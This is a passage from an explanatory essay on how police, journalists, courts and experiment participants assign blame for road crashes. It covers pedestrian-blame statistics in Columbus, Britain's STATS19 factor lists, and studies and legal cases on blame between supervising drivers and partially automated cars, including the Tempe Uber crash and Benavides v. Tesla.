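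The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the number of crashes blamed on pedestrians divided by the number blamed on drivers. An odds ratio of 2 means that a feature doubles those odds.

| Feature of the crash | Odds ratio for blaming the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian in mid-block or in a traffic lane, compared with a marked intersection | 21.9 |
| Pedestrian at an unmarked intersection, compared with a marked one | 9.5 |
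| Arterial road, compared with a local street | 2.0 |
| Each step up in the severity of the injury | 1.35 |
| Each bus stop within 50 metres | 1.30 |
| Each extra 1 mph on the speed limit | 1.09 |
| Each unmarked crosswalk within 100 metres | 0.90 |
| Vehicle turning | 0.12 |
| Driver distracted | 0.06 |

The odds that officers blame the pedestrian rise by 9% for each additional 1 mph in the speed limit, so they are about 3.6 times as high on a 40 mph road as on a 25 mph road. If officers blamed pedestrians in 20 of every 100 crashes on the slower road and drivers in the other 80, they would blame pedestrians in about 48 of every 100 on the faster one.

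The law explains much of the effect of location. Ohio drivers have the right of way over pedestrians outside crosswalks. Columbus also forbids people to cross outside crosswalks unless the crosswalks are an "unreasonable distance" apart, which its ordinance does not define. An officer who blames a pedestrian for crossing mid-block is usually applying these rules.

The rules do not obviously explain why officers blamed pedestrians more on fast arterial roads even when location was the same. Stiles and Miller suggest some bias against pedestrians in places built for cars, but say more research is needed to confirm it. Pedestrians may also take bigger risks on such roads, or leave drivers less chance to avoid them. The researchers could not separate these explanations because they had no data about individual officers and did not analyse what officers wrote in their reports.

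The effect of injury is harder to justify. Severely hurt pedestrians were more likely to be blamed, whereas in Moroi's experiment a worse outcome made people hold the perpetrator, but not the victim, more responsible. Officers may blame these pedestrians more because someone who is dead or unconscious cannot give a version of events, while the driver usually can. Pedestrians who step out suddenly may also be hit at higher speeds, which would make the officers' judgement reasonable.

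Stiles and Miller were surprised that officers were no less likely to blame the pedestrian when the driver had been speeding, and took this as another possible sign of bias in favour of drivers. The evidence is weak, because officers recorded speeding in only about 47 of the 1,518 crashes. An officer who did not see the crash may have had no way to tell how fast the car was going.

The researchers also visited four neighbourhoods with many crashes and measured the distance between signalised crossings on one main road in each. The table compares those distances with crashes on all arterial roads in the same neighbourhood.

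| Neighbourhood | Average distance between signalised crossings | Crashes at marked intersections | Crashes blamed on the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 161 m | 70% | 17.5% |
| University District | 253 m | 56% | 36% |
| Hilltop | 418 m | 31% | 46% |
| South Linden | 429 m | 12.5% | 55.5% |

South Linden is a mostly Black neighbourhood and the poorest of the four. Its main road has a 640-metre stretch with a library, a daycare centre and bus stops but no signalised crossing. Someone in the middle of that stretch would have to walk 640 metres, about eight minutes, to reach the pavement directly opposite by using a signal. Many people will cross where they are, and if a car hits them, the officer will probably record that they were outside a crosswalk.

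Four neighbourhoods are too few to prove that the distance between crossings causes the difference in blame, and South Linden had only 54 of these crashes. The regression model partly supports this explanation. The pedestrian's location had a very large effect on whether officers blamed the pedestrian, while residents' race and income had no significant effect. The number of marked crosswalks nearby had no significant effect once the model included location, so crosswalks probably affect blame mainly by changing where people cross.

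Under the omission test, a crash record is incomplete in a way that favours blaming a pedestrian if it includes that she was outside a crosswalk but leaves out that the nearest one was 300 metres away. Stiles and Miller want officers to record the distance to the nearest crossing, how long pedestrians wait at the signal and whether the road has a median. Recording these details would help, but it would give officers more to fill in, and people who work with British crash records have said that checking the entries already takes a lot of time.

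### Britain's new list of factors

British police record injury crashes in a national system called STATS19. In 2005 they began to choose up to six "contributory factors" for each crash from a list of 77, marking each as "very likely" or "possible". An officer could record a speeding driver, a wet road and a bad bend for the same crash. Letting officers name several causes evidently does not ensure that they will look beyond the driver. The Department for Transport's *Road safety factors* (2024) reports that in fatal crashes in 2022, officers recorded an error or reaction by a driver or rider in 56 percent, a problem in the road environment in 7 percent and a vehicle defect in 2 percent.

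The government has since replaced this list with a shorter one of "road safety factors", for reasons given in the Department for Transport's *STATS19 review* (2021). In interviews at eight police forces, people who worked with the system considered the contributory factors inaccurate and disliked items that depended on an officer's opinion. The list also contained duplicates and factors that officers hardly ever used. The review group wanted the new list to fit the Safe System approach and focus on things somebody could act on. It proposed 36 factors and recommended that officers record three to six per crash, with at least one for each vehicle or pedestrian.

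Over 85 percent of the 67 respondents to a consultation agreed with the plan, according to the final version of the Department for Transport's *STATS19 review* (2021). However, 23 of them were from police forces, which would have less work to do under it.

Under the Safe System approach, road designers share responsibility for crashes, but the new list gives officers fewer ways to record a bad road. The deleted factors include masked signs, defective traffic signals, poor road surfaces and a road layout such as a bend or a narrow stretch. Officers can still record a slippery surface, a deposit on the road, or a view blocked by parked vehicles, vegetation or the layout. At the scene of Zipper's crash, a British officer could choose speeding, poor observation and bad weather. The officer could record the half-hidden sign only as an obstructed view, if at all.

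The department said it deleted factors because officers rarely used them, because they appeared elsewhere on the form or in a merged category, or because police could not reasonably know them. In 2022, officers selected road layout for 30 fatal crashes and masked signs for 4. The low count for layout is weak evidence that it seldom matters, because a wide or winding road looks normal to an officer who drives the same roads every day, and Hauer and Shinar argue that investigators tend to leave out whatever they consider normal.

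The better argument for the change is that an officer at the roadside is badly placed to judge whether a bend is too sharp. If the record gives the exact location, researchers can look up the road's shape and compare the road with similar ones that have fewer crashes, which is how Hauer would look for causes. The review also recommended recording locations more precisely and proposed adding actual speed limits and average traffic speeds from other sources. Losing the road-layout code matters much less if somebody makes those comparisons.

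### The same crashes on a different form

Police forces have adopted the new list at different times, so Britain has had two systems in use at once. The Department for Transport's *Guide to road safety and contributory factors for reported road casualties* compares them for 2024, when officers used the new list in 31 percent of the crashes with at least one factor. To make the comparison, statisticians converted the old factors into the new categories.

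| Factor | Share of crashes, old list | Share of crashes, new list |
|---|---|---|
| Poor observation by a driver, rider or pedestrian | 48% | 53% |
| Aggressive, dangerous or reckless driving | 26% | 15% |
| Exceeding the speed limit | 7% | 14% |
| Surface slippery because of the weather | 6% | 11% |
| Pedestrian careless or in a hurry | 3% | 8% |
| Passing too close to another road user | 1% | 10% |

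Officers using the new list record speeding twice as often as those using the old one, and reckless driving much less often. In forces still using the old list, the shares of these factors changed little between 2022 and 2024, and the department concludes that the differences probably come from the new form. Officers also chose more factors per crash on the new form, 2.5 on average compared with 1.9. Some of the differences are relabelling, because the categories on the two lists do not match exactly.

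The Department for Transport's *STATS19 collection and use*, updated in May 2026, summarises interviews with officers and analysts in five police areas about how crash factors are recorded. One interviewee admitted to missing factors further down the list, and the order of the list differs between desktop computers and mobile devices. Another thought that officers who were "snowed under" would use the quickest method. Choosing certain factors can also lead to more investigative work. The interviews were few, but they point to influences on recording that have nothing to do with why cars crash. If a factor is recorded more often because it has moved up a menu, the increase is not evidence that it causes more crashes.

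The British figures also leave out many crashes. They cover only crashes that an officer attended and recorded at least one factor for, which made up 66 percent of the crashes reported to the police in 2024. Some injuries never reach police records. A 2005 study that Stiles and Miller cite compared police and hospital records in San Francisco and found that the police data missed about a fifth of pedestrian injuries.

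### What a longer investigation changes

British officers may choose contributory factors without a full investigation, but every fatal crash later receives one. The Department for Transport's *Contributory factors in fatal collisions* (2023) compares officers' first impressions with what the police believed once they had forensic results, using 1,053 crashes from 2021. At least 18 months after each crash, 38 police forces chose factors again from the same list.

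For fatal crashes, they dropped 36 percent of the factors that officers had originally recorded, and 41 percent of the factors in the later set were new. The overall ranking of factors barely changed because many of the changes cancelled out. Similarly, the Indiana teams' totals agreed in the 1970s, but the teams often disagreed about individual crashes.

Some changes did not cancel out. Speeding rose from 18.7 to 24.4 percent of the crashes and impairment by drugs from 5.8 to 10.1 percent, while a driver's failure to look properly fell from 26.6 to 21.7 percent. The department suggests that such errors are easier to record without a detailed investigation. An officer who sees that a car has hit a cyclist in daylight can infer that the driver did not look, while a drug test takes time. If so, some crashes recorded as "failed to look" had other causes that nobody had yet found.

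After the longer investigations, the ten most common factors all concerned drivers or riders, and slippery roads fell from 5 to 4 percent, but the department reports that some less common factors, including vehicle defects, appeared more often. So the first officers were often wrong about what a driver had done, but they do not seem to have blamed drivers for crashes that later investigators blamed on roads.

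This comparison cannot show how much roads mattered, because the later investigators were also police and chose from the same list of factors. They also filled in a spreadsheet for each crash instead of assigning factors to particular people, which may have affected their choices. In London, the original records often already included later findings, so the real difference between first and final judgements is probably larger than the figures show.

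### From the police record to the news

The Department for Transport tells users that contributory factors do not assign blame, but it does not publish them for individual crashes, partly because journalists might use them to accuse the people involved. This caution is sensible because a newspaper reader will probably take "poor observation" to mean that the driver was careless, even if a statistician may see it as a reason to consider better sight lines.

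In a 2019 study, Kelcie Ralph and colleagues examined 200 local news articles about crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. According to Stiles and Miller's summary, journalists tended to treat each crash as an isolated event and to blame the people who were not driving. A report on the collision in Zipper's story might begin "A pedestrian was hit by an SUV on Tuesday evening", which is accurate but makes the pedestrian the subject and does not mention a driver.

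A 2019 study by Tara Goddard and colleagues tested whether the way a crash is reported affects readers. In the study, 999 people each read one of three versions of a news story about a crash involving a pedestrian. One version focused on the pedestrian, another focused on the driver, and the third focused on the driver but also put the crash in the context of others. Readers of the driver-focused version blamed the pedestrian less and the driver more than readers of the pedestrian-focused version did. Adding the context made readers more inclined to consider other factors and to support road improvements for pedestrians.

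Only the first of these results is a sign of bias. The crash was the same whether a sentence began with the driver or the pedestrian, so a change in blame fails the irrelevance test. Readers who learned about other crashes had new information, and it is reasonable to suspect the road more after hearing that many people have been hit there.

The experiment also shows that a journalist who replaces "a pedestrian was hit" with "a driver hit a pedestrian" mostly moves blame from the pedestrian to the driver. That may be fairer, especially when the pedestrian has died and only the driver can talk to the police. But neither sentence would lead a reader to ask about lane widths. To raise questions like that, the reporter would need to learn about the road, for example by talking to an engineer or looking up earlier crashes there.

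### The surveyor and the police in Oxfordshire

People have noticed since at least the 1930s that the cause given for a crash depends on who is asked. The Oxfordshire comparison in Shinar's slides, 99 percent human causes against 76 percent road defects, seems to be an example, and the slides cite "Gilutz (1937)" for it. However, *Better Roads Will Save Lives* (1937), a report in the trade magazine Commercial Motor, attributes both figures to a single inquiry into four years of fatal crashes, which the county's surveyor, G. T. Bennett, carried out for a committee of the county council.

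Bennett's staff found human error in 146 of the 148 crashes. They then imagined the roads rebuilt to official recommendations, and judged that defects in the existing roads had contributed to 76 percent of the crashes. The same team produced both Oxfordshire figures, so they do not show police and engineers disagreeing about the same crashes.

Police and engineers disagreed at the time about how many accidents bad road layout caused. A *Manchester Guardian* column, which New Zealand newspapers reprinted in 1937 as *Arterial Roads* and *Bad Road Design*, compared Bennett's estimate of about 60 percent with the Ministry of Transport's figure of 3 percent, which relied mostly on reports from local police chiefs. The columnist thought the difference was often one of emphasis, because the police judged individuals and looked for guilt, while the surveyor, whose job was to protect people from error,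 blamed the road that had misled them.

Bennett reported that excessive speed could be proved to have contributed to no more than one of the 148 crashes. The Spectator's *Speed—Safe and Dangerous* (1937) agreed that fast driving was not a major cause, but doubted that motorists in Oxfordshire drove unusually slowly. Bennett could measure a blind corner years after a crash, but a car's speed left little trace. As an engineer who wanted money for roads, he also had less reason to look for evidence of speed. When British police reinvestigated fatal crashes from 2021 with modern forensic evidence, they recorded a driver exceeding the speed limit in nearly a quarter of them.

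Bennett had better evidence than judgements about individual crashes, because he could rebuild junctions and count the accidents afterwards. *Commercial Motor* reported on 60 improved junctions, which had seen 11 fatal, 22 serious and 116 minor accidents in four years. In the 12 months after the improvements, they had no fatal, 2 serious and 24 minor accidents. The yearly total fell from an average of about 37 to 26. But one year is a short period, and if Bennett chose junctions with bad records, some of the drop was probably regression to the mean.

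The county's overall record was less clear. The newspaper column credited Bennett with halving Oxfordshire's fatal accidents between 1935 and 1936. When he received similar praise in Parliament in December 1937, a minister replied that fatal accidents in the county had risen (Hansard, 1937). Bennett's supporter answered that these accidents had not happened where the roads had been improved. Two months later, the Minister of Transport accepted that the risk had fallen at the improved places (Hansard, 1938). Hauer asks for this kind of evidence, and it settled more than the argument between 60 percent and 3 percent.

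### Responsibility and prevention are different jobs

Police forces continued to attribute very few crashes to roads. In 1953, London's police attributed 244 of the 42,203 accidents they examined, about 0.6 percent, to bad roads. A writer in Commercial Motor said this was because the police can summon a driver to court, but the people who built a bad road are long gone. The magazine served the haulage trade, which wanted better roads and fewer prosecutions, but the explanation is plausible because officers mostly look for things they can act on.

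John Leeming, who had worked as Bennett's assistant, made this complaint into a book, *Road Accidents*, in 1969. According to its cover, he argued that the police only have to prove that a motorist broke the law, and that nobody asks why. If a poor sign leads many drivers to break the same rule at the same place, the police can correctly prosecute each of them and the crashes will continue. Leeming also championed motorists and thought that governments punished them too much, but someone who favours strict speed enforcement could still accept his argument about signs.

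The police can fairly reply that finding out who is responsible is their job. If a drunk driver kills a child, the family is entitled to know whether he broke the law, and a court cannot put a junction on trial. Somebody also has to decide who pays for the injuries. Gooding and Box (2022) accept this in *Road Collision Investigation Project*, a report for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity. They write that police investigations of road deaths are "quite properly" more concerned with whether to prosecute than with how to prevent a repeat. They think road safety lacks the kind of learning from accidents that other safety-critical industries have.

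Evidence that police collect at a crash can serve both prosecution and prevention, but each purpose requires asking different questions, and probably different people to ask them. Stiles and Miller suggest that police officers should train like planners, or that planners should take over some of the investigative work.

Some governments have tried dividing the work of investigating crashes. By 1937 the British transport ministry had attached accident officers to its regional engineering offices to investigate crashes with the police and local road authorities. In 2021 Columbus announced a "Rapid Response team" to examine the surroundings of every fatal crash. Such a team can check how far away the nearest crossing was without deciding whether the pedestrian broke the law. But it looks only at places where somebody has died, so it also needs data from similar streets without deaths to tell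 which features are dangerous.

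## Who is blamed when a person and automation share the driving

Crash forms and surveys mostly treat each vehicle as having one driver. Level 2 automation doesn't fit this, because the software drives while a person supervises. If such a car hits a pedestrian, the software has usually made a mistake and the person has failed to correct it. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people divide the blame, and the results appear to contradict each other.

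### Watching a system that seldom fails

People are poor at watching for something that almost never happens. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long. Drivers who supervise automation tend to pick up their phones, and their minds wander without their noticing. When they suddenly have to take over, they must work out what is happening around the car before they can steer sensibly, and an emergency may not leave time for that.

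Better software can lead to more crashes that are blamed on the driver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million miles, and that drivers who are used to correcting it catch 95 of them, leaving 5 crashes. A new version makes only 20 mistakes over the same distance, so someone who drives for an hour a day at 30 mph would meet one about every four and a half years. Drivers stop expecting mistakes and catch only 14 of the 20, which leaves 6 crashes. The driver wasn't paying attention in any of them, so a researcher who recorded one reason per crash could attribute all 6 to the driver.

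News reports from China are consistent with this but don't prove it. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* (2026) compares reports from 2015 to 2025. Distracted driving appeared as a factor in 28.7 percent of crashes involving cars with low-level automation and 9.8 percent of crashes involving other vehicles. Automation may have made drivers less attentive, or reporters may look harder for a distracted driver when they know the car could steer itself. Speeding was also more common in the automated group (24 percent versus 13.1 percent), so the difference may instead come from how the people who buy these cars drive.

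The law mostly holds the driver responsible. *The Future of Transportation*, a review of the effects of self-driving vehicles, places legal responsibility on the driver at Level 2 and below. The experiments test whether ordinary people agree.

### When both make the same mistake

The best-known experiments are in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020). They use stories in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. One driver steers and the other monitors and can override, and either can be a person or a machine. In some stories, the first driver is on a safe course and the monitor swerves into the pedestrian, so only the monitor makes a mistake. In others, the first driver heads for the pedestrian and the monitor fails to swerve away, so both make mistakes.

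In the first study, 786 Americans rated from 0 to 100 how far each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings because the answers were so similar. When only the monitor made a mistake, people rated it between 81 and 87, whether it was a person or a machine, and rated the other driver between 16 and 22. When both made a mistake, the ratings depended on who they were. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the averages:

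| Who steers and who monitors | Rating of the one steering | Rating of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Person steers, person monitors | 74 | 74 |
| Person steers, machine monitors | 78 | 53 |
| Machine steers, person monitors | 57 | 73 |
| Machine steers, machine monitors | 68 | 69 |

A person's rating hardly depends on the partner, but a machine's rating falls by 11 to 15 points when its partner is a person, even though the machine behaves identically. In a second study, a machine and a person each scored 76 when driving alone, but the machine scored only 60 or 49 when it shared the car with a person.

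People blamed the machine less both when it steered and when it had the last chance to act, so observers' frequent tendency to pick out whoever acted last doesn't explain this pattern. Participants also rated the machine and the human as equally competent, so a belief that machines drive worse doesn't explain it either. Awad and colleagues leave the reason open, but suggest that people may be unsure whether software can deserve blame, and that people generally prefer to explain an event by somebody's voluntary action.

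The gap in blame between person and machine was about 17 points in each of the first two studies. It shrank to 11 points when 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article, and to 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, who also read articles. The researchers stress that the gap ran in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups. They warn that juries will tend to absolve manufacturers when both driver and machine make a mistake. Because jurors come from the general public, the 2.6-point gap is probably the most relevant to that warning.

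Their historical argument for the warning is stronger. Before the 1960s, American car makers largely escaped liability for crash injuries to people inside their cars, because courts blamed the driver for the crash. Manufacturers did not have to design cars that protected their occupants until the law changed. Awad and colleagues think that federal rules may be necessary again for cars that share control with a driver.

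### Drivers who had little chance to react

The stories about two-driver cars did not separate drivers who could have braked from drivers who had no time to. Beckers and colleagues tried to do so with a story they told to 250 licensed drivers. In it, Robyn's partly automated car drives well for a long time, then meets a situation it cannot handle and signals Robyn to take over at once. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes.

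Each participant read one of five versions. Robyn watches the road in one, looks for a podcast for a few seconds in another, and reads the news for a few minutes in a third. In the other two, Robyn's mind drifts unintentionally to dinner or to holiday plans. Participants rated how aware Robyn was of the situation and whether Robyn could take control successfully, then how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were.

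Participants understood that Robyn, the driver, was less aware and less able to take over when distracted, but this had no significant effect on how responsible they held Robyn. In the researchers' statistical model, the car scored 65 points lower than the driver on a 100-point scale and the manufacturer 56 points lower. Participants did blame a distracted Robyn more than an attentive one, but whether Robyn had chosen a podcast or had simply started thinking about dinner made no significant difference.

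Beckers and colleagues call this unreasonable because they believe that responsibility should shrink with the ability to control the outcome. That principle is too simple for the driver listening to a podcast, who chose the distraction. A drunk driver is also less able to avoid a crash, but people don't accept drinking as an excuse, because the driver chose to drink. The daydreaming driver supports their view better. Drivers don't choose to lose concentration, and long stretches of supervising automation make it more likely, so people who blame the daydreamer as much as the podcast listener overlook a difference that ought to matter.

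Participants may not have known about the evidence that automation erodes attention. The researchers didn't mention it when they described Robyn's behaviour, and 201 of the 250 participants never or rarely drove a partly automated car. They may have pictured ordinary driving, where daydreaming seems easier to resist. This would be the fundamental attribution error again, because they would have overlooked how monotonous supervising is. Nobody has yet tested whether explaining this to participants changes their answers.

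### When people blame the machine more

Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* found that people are more lenient about mistakes in complex situations. It also compared a human driver in an ordinary car with a machine driving alone, and participants blamed the machine more for the same mistakes. A second study with 317 people added unfamiliar situations, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. People again blamed the machine more in the unfamiliar and complex situations, but the result for simple ones was inconclusive.

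The researchers had expected people to be more lenient about mistakes made in situations that are hard for that kind of driver, whether human or machine. They considered whether participants were disappointed because they had expected the machine to perform better, but participants thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving. Another possibility is that people hold machines to a higher standard regardless of how well they expect them to perform.

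Judges showed a similar pattern. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 967 trial judges hypothetical crashes, and the judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one in identical circumstances. This difference can be defended. According to a summary of the study on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a self-driving car crashes because a team of expert engineers planned badly, while a person crashes through ordinary inattention, and people rightly expect more of the engineers. But the judges also rated the same injury as more serious when a self-driving car had caused it. This fails the irrelevance test, because an injury's severity doesn't depend on who or what was driving.

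The difference in blame can disappear when people know more about a crash. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) asked 2,647 people to act as investigators of a collision at a busy intersection. When participants knew only the outline, they blamed a self-driving car slightly more than a human taxi driver, with averages of 64.0 and 59.8 out of 100. They blamed the two equally after learning whether the crash had been foreseeable, whether the driver could have prevented it, whether the driver had tried to, and whether the driver had wanted or intended it.

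Participants blamed the company behind the self-driving car more than the taxi driver's company (68.4 against 34.8). They even blamed the victim somewhat more when the other car was self-driving (26.3 against 20.9), which is hard to justify, since the victim did the same thing in both versions.

A self-driving car can also be blamed for a crash that someone else caused. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested this with accidents in which the self-driving car was not at fault. Participants held its maker more liable than either a human driver in the same position or the maker of that driver's car. Their explanation is that an automated car stands out, so people ask what it could have done differently, which they seldom ask about an ordinary car that someone else has run into. A real case of this kind occurred in San Francisco, where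 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, conclude that manufacturers have good reason to worry about what juries will do.

### Who had control, and what people imagine instead

Much of the conflict disappears once one asks whether a person in the car could have taken over.

| Study | Who was driving | Whom people blamed more |
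|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Person and machine together, both making a mistake | The person |
| Beckers and colleagues | Machine, with a person who must take over | The person |
| *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* | Person alone or machine alone | The machine |
| Rachlinski and Wistrich | Person alone or machine alone | The machine |
| Stojilović and colleagues | Person alone or machine alone | The machine at first, then neither |

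In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, Pöllänen, Read and colleagues (2020) asked 396 people to divide blame for crashes between a vehicle and a pedestrian. When the car was fully autonomous, participants put little blage on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. Beckers and colleagues report that in the same study, a driver who could override the automation received about as much blame as one driving manually. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, also found that blame shifted to others as the human became less involved.

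Control affects blame partly by changing how people imagine the crash could have been avoided. If a supervising driver is in the seat, people can easily imagine that person looking up and braking, but few can picture a change to the code that would have prevented the crash. If nobody is in the seat, people most easily compare the machine with a careful human driver who would have stopped, and the machine looks worse.

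An exception in another study supports this explanation. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, people blamed automated cars more than human drivers in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, as Stojilović and colleagues describe it, a car passes a stopped bus and hits pedestrians crossing in front of it, and people blamed the human driver more. The researchers argue that a person should know that a stopped bus means pedestrians, while participants did not expect software to make that connection. If so, participants could easily imagine the person slowing down but not the machine.

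Rules about who is supposed to do what also shape these imagined alternatives. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether it was a person or a machine, and that blaming one agent more led them to blame the other less. A Level 2 driver is clearly required to watch the road, but few people could say what rule the software has broken when it misreads a shadow. That difference alone would lead people to blame the driver more and, as a result, the software less.

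Not all findings agree. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes an experiment in which people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human driver of a semi-automated car. Results may depend on whether the story presents the automation as what went wrong or has both the driver and the automation fail.

People can also hold someone responsible who had no control. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024, *Engineering*) found that participants in China and South Korea held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than ordinary taxi passengers. Participants did not think the occupants had more control over the driving, but expected them to foresee what might happen if they used such a car. They apparently thought the occupants could have chosen not to get in.

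Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about a self-driving ambulance whose crew need not touch the wheel or pedals. When asked who would be most responsible for a crash on a non-emergency trip, 21 chose the crew on board, 8 the system or its manufacturer, and 5 the fire department. The sample is tiny, but the staff were judging their own profession, so outsiders underrating somebody else's situation can't explain the result. They may think that whoever is in charge of an ambulance is responsible for it.

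### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes, you could still be the one* applies a similar idea to cars, warning that humans may become "liability sponges".

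The crumple zone idea makes one claim about control and another about blame, and each needs evidence. Participants in the Robyn experiment accepted the claim about control and still held the driver mainly responsible. The two-driver stories support the idea only in part, because sharing the driving lowered the machine's blame rating but hardly raised the person's.

Press coverage of the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016, comes closer to what Elish described. Neither the Level 2 system nor the driver braked for a white trailer against a bright sky. A rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but according to Awad and colleagues, investigators later found no evidence of this. NHTSA did not find Tesla at fault.

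### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across a wide road. It was the first time an automated car had killed a pedestrian. Uber eventually wanted the software to work without a driver, but during testing an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had much the same job as a Level 2 driver. Vasquez was looking away from the road in the seconds before the impact.

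*Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) lists the different explanations that soon followed the crash. The police at first blamed Herzberg, because crossing there was illegal. Volvo said that its collision avoidance system would have prevented the crash if Uber had not switched it off. The company that made the car's laser sensor said that the sensor could detect a pedestrian but did not decide when to brake. Critics faulted Uber for putting only one person in the car, and also faulted the road's layout, which favoured cars. These are all counterfactual claims, as the paper observes, and several of them can be true together.

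The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, had to rank them. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone was distracting her. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, quotes its list of contributing factors:

- Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, oversaw its operators ineffectively and had no adequate way of dealing with their "automation complacency", the loss of attention that sets in when a system seems reliable. The NTSB traced all three to a poor safety culture.
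- Herzberg, who was impaired, crossed outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

Green, who writes on human perception and accidents, finds the ranking astonishing because the same report explains at length why people in this job stop paying attention. Vasquez had completed the route more than 70 times, and Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. By Green's account, the software took more than four seconds to identify Herzberg and did so only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then held back its alert for another second because Uber had built in a delay to reduce false alarms.

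He suspects that the NTSB chose the "probable cause" because it came last and called everything earlier a "contributing factor". This is a guess about its reasoning, but the result looks much like the critical reason in NHTSA's survey. The NTSB did say that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The same could be said if the company had kept two people in the car, so the but-for test does not separate the probable cause from the contributing factors.

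The double-standard test exposes a flaw in Green's own ranking. He excuses Vasquez because anybody's attention would have drifted, but says Herzberg's behaviour was probably the major cause because she could see the headlights and could have waited. Pedestrians also misjudge traffic for equally ordinary reasons. His judgement of Uber is sounder, because the company had months to think about the risk while the two women had seconds.

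In 2019 a county prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Vasquez, for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She was the only one held criminally responsible, as Elish would predict. The NTSB's report, however, criticised Uber far more than it criticised her, though this is not clear from the probable cause alone.

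### What the driver agreed to

Many people think that blaming the supervisor is correct. Most of the participants' comments in the Robyn experiment took this view. They said that a driver who buys or uses a partly automated car makes a voluntary commitment, that the manual explains what the driver must do, and that Robyn did not keep that commitment. Manufacturers agree. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* reports that after the 2016 crash, Tesla emphasised that its customers had to assume "control and responsibility".

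Courts have long reasoned in the same way about simpler devices. In *State v. Packin*, a 1969 New Jersey case, a driver charged with speeding blamed his cruise control, and the judge held that someone who hands a task to an automatic device is still responsible for that task. A practical argument for holding drivers responsible is that some would watch the road even less if they knew the manufacturer would take the blame. Awad and colleagues have a similar worry, that people could learn not to correct a machine's mistake so that the blame stays with the machine.

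Like a driver supervising automation, a lifeguard watches for something that seldom happens. If a swimmer drowns while the lifeguard is reading a novel, the pool's usual calm is no excuse. But lifeguards are rotated because attention fades, and an employer who left one in the chair all day would share the blame for a drowning. The lifeguard is responsible for keeping the promise to watch, but the employer also has a duty not to rely on a promise that nobody could keep.

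*Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, an ethical analysis, similarly argues that blaming users for failing to intervene is legitimate only if they had a real chance to do so. By this standard, a driver who reads the news for several minutes has little ground to object to being blamed. A driver whose attention lapses for two seconds after an hour of flawless automated driving has a much stronger objection, as does one who was watching but received the alert a fifth of a second before impact.

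The argument from duty therefore justifies blaming many supervising drivers, but it doesn't show that only they should be blamed, because a driver's breach of duty doesn't change what the manufacturer did. New York's highest court reasoned this way in the Turturro case, where the driver's speeding was foreseeable. Driver distraction is also easy to foresee when a car steers itself.

### Benavides v. Tesla

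The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in a 2026 overview that the United States has no federal rule on how to divide liability for these crashes, so injured people sue under state product liability law. The most important such case began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to it. She died and he was badly hurt.

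McGee settled with the victims separately, and the case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed, and he had taken his eyes off the road.

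In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

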